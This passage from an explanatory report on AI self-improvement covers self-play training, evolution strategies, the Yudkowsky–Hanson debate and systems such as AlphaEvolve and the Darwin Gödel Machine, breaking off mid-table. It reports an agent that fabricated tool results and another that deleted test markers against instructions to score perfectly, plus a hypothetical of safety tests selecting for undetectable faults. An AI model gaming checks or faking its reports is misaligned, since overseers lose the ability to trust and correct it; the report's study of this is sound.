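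Agents can also learn from tasks they write themselves. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a 30-billion-weight agent trained on its own tasks scored 59.7 on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, compared with 62.7 after reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. Training by self-play and then on the human-written tasks added another 6.6 points, but also involved more training.

The source of the check differs considerably between systems. The rows on SPICE, R-Zero and Agent0 draw on *Learning What to Practice* (2026).

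| System | Who writes the problems | What checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | People | Answer keys and test programs |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python |
| Bailey and colleagues' system | People write the targets, the model writes easier versions | The Lean compiler |
| SPICE | The model, using documents | Answers that the model drew from the documents |
| R-Zero | The model | Agreement among the model's own answers |
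| Agent0 | The model, with tools | A majority vote of the model's own answers |

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also removed the human text. Two tiny networks started from random weights. A generator wrote programs in a minimal language, and a learner tried to predict their output one byte at a time. The generator earned a reward when a program's output pushed the learner's weights in the direction they had recently been moving. Random output earned little because, although it is hard to predict, it doesn't push the weights in a consistent direction.

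The learner became steadily better at predicting text, images and music without training on any natural data, although Cowsik and colleagues did use natural data to choose some of the training settings. The generator also discovered programs for patterns such as the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The researchers then trained new learners on data from earlier and later generators, with the same budget, and the later data worked better. This resembles the same-start comparison that most papers on recursive self-improvement lack. However, the networks had fewer than 25 million weights and could not learn facts about the world this way.

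### The gap between generating and verifying

R-Zero levels off after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026). A likely reason is that its check comes from the model's own answers. A model can learn from its own judgement only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers.

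Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are right. It then judges them and accepts 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 67% right, so the gap between their accuracy and that of the full set is 17 percentage points. Training on them moves the model towards 67% accuracy, but it also teaches the model to write the kinds of wrong answer that it accepts. If its judgement stays the same, it will accept nearly everything in the next round, so the gap will have closed and another round won't raise accuracy above 67%.

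Song and colleagues measured this in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Models with more pretraining generally had larger gaps, but repeated self-training closed the gap within two or three rounds. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, cite similar results for models that revise their answers without further training. These revisions stop helping after a few passes, and without outside feedback they can make answers worse.

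A proof checker maintains the gap for longer because it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. Every accepted proof is correct, so the gap is 1 − p for a problem the model solves at rate p. Gains still stop when the model solves the problem every time, or when p is so small that there are no correct proofs to accept. Systems such as Bailey and colleagues' are designed to keep supplying problems between those extremes.

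### Differentiating through the learning

In all of these experiments, people chose the rule that turns scores into weight changes. A system can learn part of that rule by gradient descent too. Let θ be the model's weights and η a setting of the training rule, such as the step size. The inner loop trains the model, and the outer loop adjusts η to reduce the error that remains afterwards:

θ′(η) = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

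η ← η − β ∇L_test(θ′(η)) · dθ′/dη.

The last factor, dθ′/dη, measures how a change in the setting would have changed the trained weights. For a single update, it equals −∇L_train(θ).

The courier model from the first section, which started with an error of 25 and slopes of −10 and −20, makes this concrete. With step size η, one update leaves an error of (5 − 50η)². At η = 0.01 this is 20.25, and its slope with respect to η is 2 × 4.5 × (−50) = −450. The slope is negative, so a larger step size would have been better. With an outer step size β of 0.00001, the outer loop raises η to 0.0145, and the same update would then leave an error of 18.3. (A real system would measure the final error on trips that it had not trained on.)

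Gradient descent has now improved how the model learns, but a person had to choose the step size β. A third loop could adjust β, but it would need its own step size. Long training runs are also a problem. Each update depends on all the earlier ones, so tracing a setting's influence through thousands of updates takes a lot of memory and can become unstable. Researchers usually trace that influence through only a short stretch of training.

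### A learned reinforcement-learning rule

Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most impressive use of this method in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), where they replaced most of a hand-written reinforcement-learning rule with a neural network. The network takes an agent's actions, predictions and subsequent rewards as input, and outputs targets for updating the agent. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the learned rule can include new quantities that are useful for agents to track.

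Many agents learned to play 57 Atari video games using the current version of a learning rule. An outer loop then differentiated through their updates and changed the rule so that they would collect more reward. The resulting rule, Disco57, outperformed the best hand-designed rules on Atari. It also outperformed them on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it, so its advantage was not limited to Atari. A second rule, discovered with 103 games and other environments, transferred even better.

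Gradient descent produced Disco57, which is a real improvement in a training procedure. But the outer loop used a conventional, human-designed method, and the researchers did not use Disco57 to discover its own replacement. The agents were game players rather than language models, and games give an exact score after a short time. Evaluating a rule for pretraining a frontier model would take far more computation.

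### SEAL and forgetting

SEAL, from Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025), lets a language model write its own fine-tuning data. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. Ordinary gradient descent trains a copy of the model on this text, and the copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop tries several self-edits and trains the model to write more like those that led to good answers. This loop uses trial and error instead of differentiating through the inner training, and it requires a small training run for each self-edit.

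The experiment used a 7-billion-weight model and questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Training data for the passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% |

Training on SEAL's data worked slightly better than training on data from a much stronger model, which suggests that the outer loop trained the model to write text that is easy to learn from. But people had written the questions and answers that determined the reward. When the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages fell steadily. Retraining on old data could reduce this forgetting but would require more computation. A system meant to keep improving for a long time would have to solve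 this problem.

### Whether later rounds help more

The experiments differ in what they allowed to change and in whether the gains shrank from round to round.

| Experiment | What stayed fixed | Effect of later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, network design, search method | Fast gains at first, then slower ones |
| STaR | Questions, answer key, training recipe | Gains until a plateau |
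| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Questions, scoring and update rules | Gains throughout, steepest early on |
| Absolute Zero | Task types, reward formulas, Python | The 3-billion-weight model levelled off; larger ones still improved after 200 steps |
| Bailey and colleagues | Target statements, Lean, the Guide | Slowing gains, with an estimated ceiling of 67% |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Programming language, reward formula, update rule | Later generators made better data, but each further gain took more computation |
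| Oh and colleagues | Outer objective and outer training method | No second round with the discovered rule |
| SEAL | Questions, reward, outer training method | Two rounds to pass GPT-4.1's data, then smaller gains |

None of these experiments shows a later round clearly helping more than an earlier one. Part of the slowdown comes from the measurements, since a score can't exceed 100% and the remaining problems are usually the hardest. The results also depend on what the systems could change. Pu and colleagues distinguish a system's learning biases, the preferences that guide how it learns from experience, from the procedure that revises those biases. Oh and colleagues' system and SEAL changed how a model learns but kept that procedure fixed, so neither experiment could test whether a system gets better at improving its own training.

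## How directed improvement differs from evolutionary selection

In almost all of these experiments, the procedure that made the improvements stayed the same. Biological evolution has also worked in nearly the same way for billions of years, yet it produced eyes, wings and human brains. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly often describe evolution as a slow process that a designer with foresight could easily beat. Others reply that foresight helps less than it seems to. Judging these arguments requires distinguishing natural selection from both gradient descent and intentional design.

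### Selection, gradient descent and design

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some individuals leave more offspring than others. Mutations create new differences regardless of what the organism needs. A cold winter doesn't make mutations for thicker fur more likely, though animals that already have them are more likely to survive it. Small gains can still add up. *A misguided article on why the theory of evolution is obsolete*, a post on a biology blog, describes a 1994 model by Nilsson and Pelger in which a light-sensitive spot evolves into a camera-like eye within a few hundred thousand years, under conservative assumptions about mutation rates and selection.

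Gradient descent uses the slopes of the error to determine which way to change each weight, so it doesn't need variants to select from. But these slopes describe the error only near the current weights. The calculation doesn't represent the finished network or predict where the next thousand steps will lead.

A designer has a goal, predicts what a change will do before making it, and can change many parts at once. To turn a petrol car into an electric one, an engineer removes the engine and fuel tank and installs a motor and battery. A car with only half of these changes doesn't run, so a process that required every step to improve the car could not convert it this way.

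In the courier model, selection would change both weights at random and keep the new pair if the prediction improved. Gradient descent would raise the stop weight twice as much as the distance weight. A designer could time a few deliveries, find that each stop takes about 3 minutes, and set the stop weight directly. She might also notice that trips take longer at rush hour and add the time of day as a third input.

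| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Intentional design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where changes come from | Random mutation | Slopes of the error | Predictions about their effects |
| What determines which changes last | Number of surviving offspring | Effect on the measured error | The designer's judgement and tests |
| Can it plan for a temporary loss? | No | No | Yes |

Gradient descent is therefore directed without being intentional. The intention comes from whoever chooses the data, the objective and the rest of the training setup. A person has usually made these choices, but in the cycle described earlier, model A did part of this work when it proposed and tested changes to the recipe. For this to count as design, A only needs to represent a target and use predictions to choose between changes. It doesn't need to be conscious or to want a better successor. Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve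 and the Darwin Gödel Machine, combine deliberate changes written by a model with selection among the results.

### How much a random trial reveals

Suppose a program makes two variants of a model, tests both and keeps the better one. The comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information about how to improve the model. Choosing the best of 30 variants provides at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A gradient gives a separate slope for every weight. With 1,000 weights, just recording whether each should go up or down takes 1,000 bits, although many of those weights may hardly matter. Calculating all the slopes takes only about twice as much computation as running the model once.

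Geometry gives a similar contrast. We can measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model with d weights, the squares of a step's overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. A random step is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average squared overlap with each of these directions, including the gradient's, is 1/d, and its typical overlap is 1/√d.

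| Number of weights | Typical overlap of a random step with the gradient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 7 billion | 0.0012% |

Half of all small random steps in a model's weights make the model worse. With 1,000 weights, a random step that helps typically gives about 3% of the improvement of a gradient step of the same length.

### Small populations and very large models

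By this count, random changes should be almost useless for training a language model. Since 2025, however, several research groups have used them successfully, with a method called evolution strategies. The program makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then updates the original model with

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

θ is the model's weights and α is the step size. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise and σ sets the size of the changes. Zᵢ is the copy's score, standardised against the group as in GRPO. The program discards the copies and keeps only the weighted average of their changes.

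The courier model shows why this works. For simplicity, we use four hand-picked changes instead of random ones, set σ to 0.1, and define the score as minus the error.

| Change | Error | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Distance weight +0.1 | 24.01 | +0.64 |
| Distance weight −0.1 | 26.01 | −0.62 |
| Stop weight +0.1 | 23.04 | +1.26 |
| Stop weight −0.1 | 27.04 | −1.27 |

The average in the formula is 0.32 for the distance weight and 0.63 for the stop weight, so the update raises the stop weight about twice as much. Gradient descent would do the same, but this program measured only scores and never calculated a slope.

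Earlier researchers typically used at least 10,000 copies of a model per update, and their models had a few million weights or fewer. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used 30 copies to tune every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Tuning raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method they tried reached 55.1%. They adjusted the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run. The result is impressive, although Countdown is a narrow test.

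In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. For long periods, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Replacing the original with the best copy would have made it worse. Moving it a much shorter distance towards the best copy helped, but less than using the weighted average of all 30.

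The randomly changed copies are useful even when they all score worse than the original model. In a space with billions of dimensions, these random changes have almost exactly the same length, so disturbing the weights lowers each copy's score by roughly the same amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which changes pointed in a better direction.

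The overlap calculation is still correct here. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, Dailey and colleagues estimate that each update moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The simple count misleads because it measures how much of the movement is wasted, when what matters is how much harm the wasted movement does. In a simplified model of the scoring landscape, the expected improvement from one update is roughly

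αS − α²C/(2N),

where S measures how strongly the scores reveal the useful direction, and C is the total downward curvature across all directions. The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. A billion directions in which the score stays flat add nothing to C, so noise in those directions is harmless. More copies reduce the penalty, but once it is small they bring little further gain. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per update levelled off at around 30 copies.

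Other evidence also suggests that only a few directions matter. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites one study in which a small number of directions accounted for most of the improvement from fine-tuning, and another in which models learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 numbers. Repeated updates also make useful movement a larger share of the total. If the useful direction stayed the same for 500 updates, the useful movement would add up to 500 times that of one update. The random movements would partly cancel and reach only about 22 times the length of one, so the ratio of random to useful movement would fall from 15,000 to under 700.

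It isn't clear how few copies are enough. Cho and Han (2026) report in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that two can suffice for some capable models if the scores are not standardised, and that one can work when the score is a finely graded error instead of right or wrong. Random movement may also eventually carry a model too far from its pretrained state, so *Hyper-ES* (2026) restricts the search to a small set of directions already known to reduce the error.

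These results are little evidence of whether random variation could train a model from scratch, because the models had already been pretrained with gradient descent. Pretraining left them in a state where many random changes are harmless and some are useful. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining itself requires large populations. Evolution strategies also don't fit neatly into the table of three processes. They make random changes, as natural selection does, but they combine the scores of those changes into a direction for updating the model, which is closer to gradient descent.

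### Yudkowsky and Hanson on self-redesign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea of seed AI, draws a different contrast with evolution. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he distinguished a process from the things it improves. In his account, mutation and selection produced increasingly complex organisms, such as cats and butterflies, but these organisms did not change how evolution works. He allowed for a few exceptions, including cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which lets genes from different parents combine.

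He made a similar argument about people. Writing and science help us think, but nobody has been able to redesign the brain itself. Knowledge has grown faster and faster because discoveries lead to other discoveries, even though the brains making them have stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such fixed part. If it were too weak to find useful changes, it would not improve, but above some threshold each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

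In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in terms of a number k, the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is slightly above 1, growth continues at a moderate pace, and if k is far above 1, growth is explosive. He borrowed the idea from nuclear physics. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes.

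Yudkowsky's evidence for a high k comes partly from human ancestry. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so big gains in intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. He acknowledges that this argument is greatly oversimplified. It also relies on how hard the improvements were for natural selection to find, and a designer might find different ones easy or hard.

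Hanson replied that being able to change yourself is different from knowing which changes would help. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Using its own tools hadn't made the team dramatically better at improving them. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

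Hanson also argued that history doesn't fit Yudkowsky's theory very well. Humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar amount when they arrived, but he thought Yudkowsky's theory implied a much larger jump for the arrival of humans. Yudkowsky answered that population and economic output are poor measures of how quickly a process finds better designs. A better weapon, for example, may be a real improvement without making anybody richer. Hanson found this unsatisfying because a theory that can't be connected to the historical record is hard to test.

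Hanson still holds much the same view. AI Impacts, a research group, reports his argument that most innovation comes in many small steps and an occasional larger one, and that, judging by citation counts, no field of science depends mainly on a few huge advances. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he argues that very large jumps, broadly useful technologies and powerful secrets that last are each rare, so a combination of all three is rarer still.

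The incremental-progress argument for self-improvement shares Hanson's premise, since a company could run thousands of agents to look for small improvements. Hanson's reply is a stronger objection to one system suddenly overtaking the world than to rapid progress by a large company or industry. It also does not settle whether agents with the same weights can replace a varied community of people, who notice different problems because they use the tools for different purposes.

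### Human evolution as a guide to AI training

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI ability like the one that took humans from stone tools to Moon landings in a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them. If a brain updates itself just twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. Humans leapt ahead by using culture to pass on learning that had previously been lost. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

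AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They spend most of their computing power on one large model and keep its weights, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them and slightly adjusting the recipe. A future AI therefore couldn't gain a similar advantage by eliminating such waste. Pope still considers rapid progress possible, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they collect useful training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and thinks developers could study them in advance by experimenting on existing systems.

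His argument depends on his explanation for the human jump, which is uncertain. Many animals pass on some knowledge, for example when the young imitate their parents. The decisive change may have been something else, such as symbolic language, fire or cooperation in large groups. If so, removing a bottleneck between generations explains only part of the jump, and we can't rule out a comparable one in AI.

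The best reply, Byrnes (2025), *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but argues that Pope leaves out most of what makes human knowledge grow. People have to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without a fixed limit. Pope focuses on generating and sharing, which language models already do well. An AI that could also select good ideas and keep building on them could move far beyond existing knowledge.

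Byrnes also distinguishes between selecting ideas by testing them against the world and selecting them by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else we know. Evolution relies entirely on tests. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, even without a proof checker or any new data. Experimental scientists use discernment to decide which measurements are worth making, and some achieve far more than others with the same amount of data.

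Pope is right that human evolution alone gives little reason to expect a sudden jump, but this doesn't make one unlikely. Byrnes points to a possible cause in AI: systems that can judge ideas well in fields with no quick test. In January 2025 he thought publicly available models lacked the full combination of abilities this requires to any significant degree, but added that the next ones might have it. Judging ideas in this way is close to the research judgement on which the case for full automation depends.

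### Blind trial within design

Design may also be more like evolution than it appears. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that people can't know in advance which of their new ideas will succeed, not that all ideas are equally likely. When we appear to see a solution directly, we are using knowledge from earlier trials. Much of the trial and error also happens in our heads, where a bad idea does little harm.

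Foresight of this kind can still save a lot of work. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, so somebody trying them in turn needs about 500 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, she can solve the dials separately in about 17 attempts, roughly 30 times fewer. She still has to guess each digit, and somebody first had to discover that the dials click. Model A likewise had reasons for its proposed changes to the training recipe, but it needed experiments to find out which worked. Campbell's argument therefore implies that experiments will remain necessary at the edge of knowledge, but not that designers are as slow as evolution.

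Having a goal can even make a search worse. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through a hard maze. When they selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. The correct route first led away from the exit, so this score favored robots that ended up in dead ends near it. When they ignored the exit and selected networks whose robots finished somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

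Searching for novelty doesn't always work. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, their method usually failed too, because robots could always find somewhere new in the empty space outside. A designer with a map would simply follow the correct route, but Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious projects have no map. For example, engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and these later became essential for training neural networks. Someone in 1995 who funded only work that clearly led towards AI would probably have ignored them. An automated researcher that accepts only changes that immediately raise a benchmark score could miss similar opportunities, whereas one with good judgement might keep an idea that does worse at first.

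### Speed and the traits that persist

People design the training of AI systems, so AI development has already moved from natural selection to intentional design. That move should make improvement enormously faster, but it can't be made a second time when a model takes over the design work. Any further acceleration has to come from the model being faster, running in more copies or making better predictions, and the slowness of evolution can't be used to estimate how large those gains would be. Yudkowsky does identify one real difference between the two kinds of designer. A model can help design the successor that takes over its job, whereas human researchers can't redesign their own brains.

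The three processes also preserve different traits. Natural selection preserves whatever helps genes spread, including traits that are bad for the animal that carries them. Gradient descent preserves whatever reduces the measured error, along with side effects that don't affect that error. A designer can reject a trait she dislikes or expects to cause trouble later, even if it scores well, but she has to notice it first.

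Selection can still occur in AI development when nobody intends it and no model is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a company trains 100 variants of a model, of which 80 have a hidden fault, and its safety test detects the fault nine times out of ten. If the other 20 all pass, 28 variants get through and 8 of them are faulty. The faulty share has fallen from 80% to 29%, but every remaining fault is one that the test missed. If the company builds later models from these 28 variants, and the later models inherit the fault in a form that is hard to detect, repeating the same test will gradually favour faults that it can't detect.

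Even a trait that a designer chose carefully can have unexpected effects when conditions change. Byrnes imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and gave them a taste for sugar so that they would eat well. If she returned today, she would find that people still have that taste but now live in a world where ice cream is everywhere.

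## Systems that combine model-written changes with selection

Gradient descent can't edit a computer program directly, because code has no gradient. Random mutation also works poorly, because changing one character usually does nothing or breaks the program. But language models can propose sensible changes, and since 2023 researchers have used them in evolutionary searches. A model writes new versions of a program, automatic tests score them, and the better or more unusual versions become the starting points for the next round.

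### Informed changes, blind tests

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes such a system in biological terms. The language model "mutates" programs, and the scoring function measures their fitness. These mutations are far from random. In an example from *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the program is training code for an image classifier, and a random edit would probably stop the code from running. The model receives the current version, whose classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier one that reached 79.6%. Its output describes a network with three blocks of layers as too small, adds three more blocks, and switches to an optimiser that discourages large weights.

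The model predicts that its change will help, so this part of the loop is design. Selection begins when the system trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy, which does not depend on how convincing the model's argument was.

Keeping only the top-scoring program would risk a dead end like the one that trapped the maze robots in the previous section. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in traits such as length and complexity. The best short program might survive even if every long one scores higher, and a later edit might make it the highest scorer.

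### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
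3. A Gemini model writes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
4. Evaluators run the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad versions drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many of the proposed changes, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote fewer but better ones. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used small models to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of model outputs and didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and works better with stronger models. It needs only thousands of outputs, apparently because better proposals replaced much of the trial and error.

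Selection still matters. Novikov and colleagues tested the system on two mathematical tasks, removing one part at a time. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of an evolved one. They also got worse when the prompt had no background information or when the system used only a small model.

AlphaEvolve is best known for finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and over 15 successive edits it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error. A language model and a selection process therefore redesigned a gradient-descent procedure, although it was one for algebra rather than for training language models.

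At Google, the reported savings were smaller but more relevant to AI development:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of total computing resources |
| Code for matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, which cut training time by 1% |
| Code for attention, a core operation of transformers | 32% faster |

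The second row illustrates Amdahl's law. Making an operation 23% faster saves about 19% of its time, so an overall saving of 1% suggests that the operation took only about 5% of training time.

Gemini powered AlphaEvolve, which then sped up Gemini's training, so the feedback loop is real but weak. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% saving for each of ten successive Gemini models, training the last would still take about 90% of the original time. AlphaEvolve also did not change its own search method, apart from an option to evolve some of the instructions in its prompts. Stronger models improve AlphaEvolve, but Novikov and colleagues did not test whether the savings it found made a later version better at finding more.

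Google has since used the system much more widely. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update from Google DeepMind, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers and later added that the system had become generally available in July 2026. The May update lists only successes, so we can't tell from it how often AlphaEvolve fails to find anything useful.

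People also do a lot of work before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. A claim like "two days instead of months" may leave out this preparation. In Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

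### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler loop called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the file that trains a small language model, then trains the model for at most five minutes. If the model's error on held-out text falls, the edited file becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous version. The loop has no archive of alternative versions, so each new edit starts from the last version kept.

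According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent may change the model's architecture, optimiser and training loop, but not the data preparation or the evaluation. The three parts it may change are among the five things that an ordinary training run leaves fixed. The system is therefore a small working version of the cycle in which model A designed training runs for its successor.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 attempts. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and was surprised that the agent found so much. He then applied all 20 changes to a model with twice as many layers, and it trained 11% faster. This test was important because some of the changes might have been flukes or have helped only in short runs of a small model.

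The agent ran on an existing commercial model and improved a separate model that was far too small to do research, so the agent itself didn't get better at making improvements. For the agent to improve itself, somebody would have to use the same method on the model that powers it, where a single experiment can take far more than five minutes of computing.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine does modify itself, but only its scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had a tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files.

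In each round, the system chooses a parent from its archive of agents. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, creating a child. The child must solve some coding tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

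1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with many children | 50% | 9 | 22% |
| Slightly weaker, with one child | 40% | 1 | 58% |
| Weak and new | 20% | 0 | 20% |

Even the weak agent has a reasonable chance of being selected. This was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents.

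After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. One change let the agent replace a specific passage instead of rewriting the whole file. Others made it attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some drop in the gain on the full set is normal when a system picks the best of many noisy scores.

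The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always build on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later version. Self-modification also helped, but less. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and a run in which the original agent made every edit still gained 19. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

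Some gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A scaffold may help a new model little if it compensates for weaknesses that model doesn't have.

Some evidence suggests that later agents were better at improving themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. This suggests that evolved agents produced broken agents less often, though it doesn't show that they were better at choosing what to improve. o1 proposed the improvements, and its instructions stayed the same throughout, as did the rule for choosing parent agents.

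### A perfect score without a solution

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed one of its tests. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result, so Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping this. Their test, which had a maximum score of 2, added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the test counted that as a faked tool call.

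One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements, such as deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers that the test relied on, despite instructions not to change them, and it still made up results. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents. Agents gamed the test more often when they could see that code.

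Selecting on score alone would favour the second agent. The researchers found the problem by reading the change, which is practical for a few lines of code but much harder for thousands of changes over many generations.

### Letting the improver change

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later made one of the fixed parts editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains an agent for the task and an improver, which decides what to change and writes the new code. The improver can rewrite itself as well as the agent. The underlying language model and the tasks stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

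Practice at coding can help an agent edit its own code, but practice at reviewing papers probably won't. Hyperagents improved at reviewing anyway. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the best agents reached a median test score of 0.71 over five runs, compared with 0 when the improver stayed fixed. (The starting agent also scored 0, but only because its answers were in the wrong format.)

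The researchers then tested directly whether the improver had become better. They took improvers that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot control and gave them the new task of building an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver could make 50 new agents but could not change itself.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
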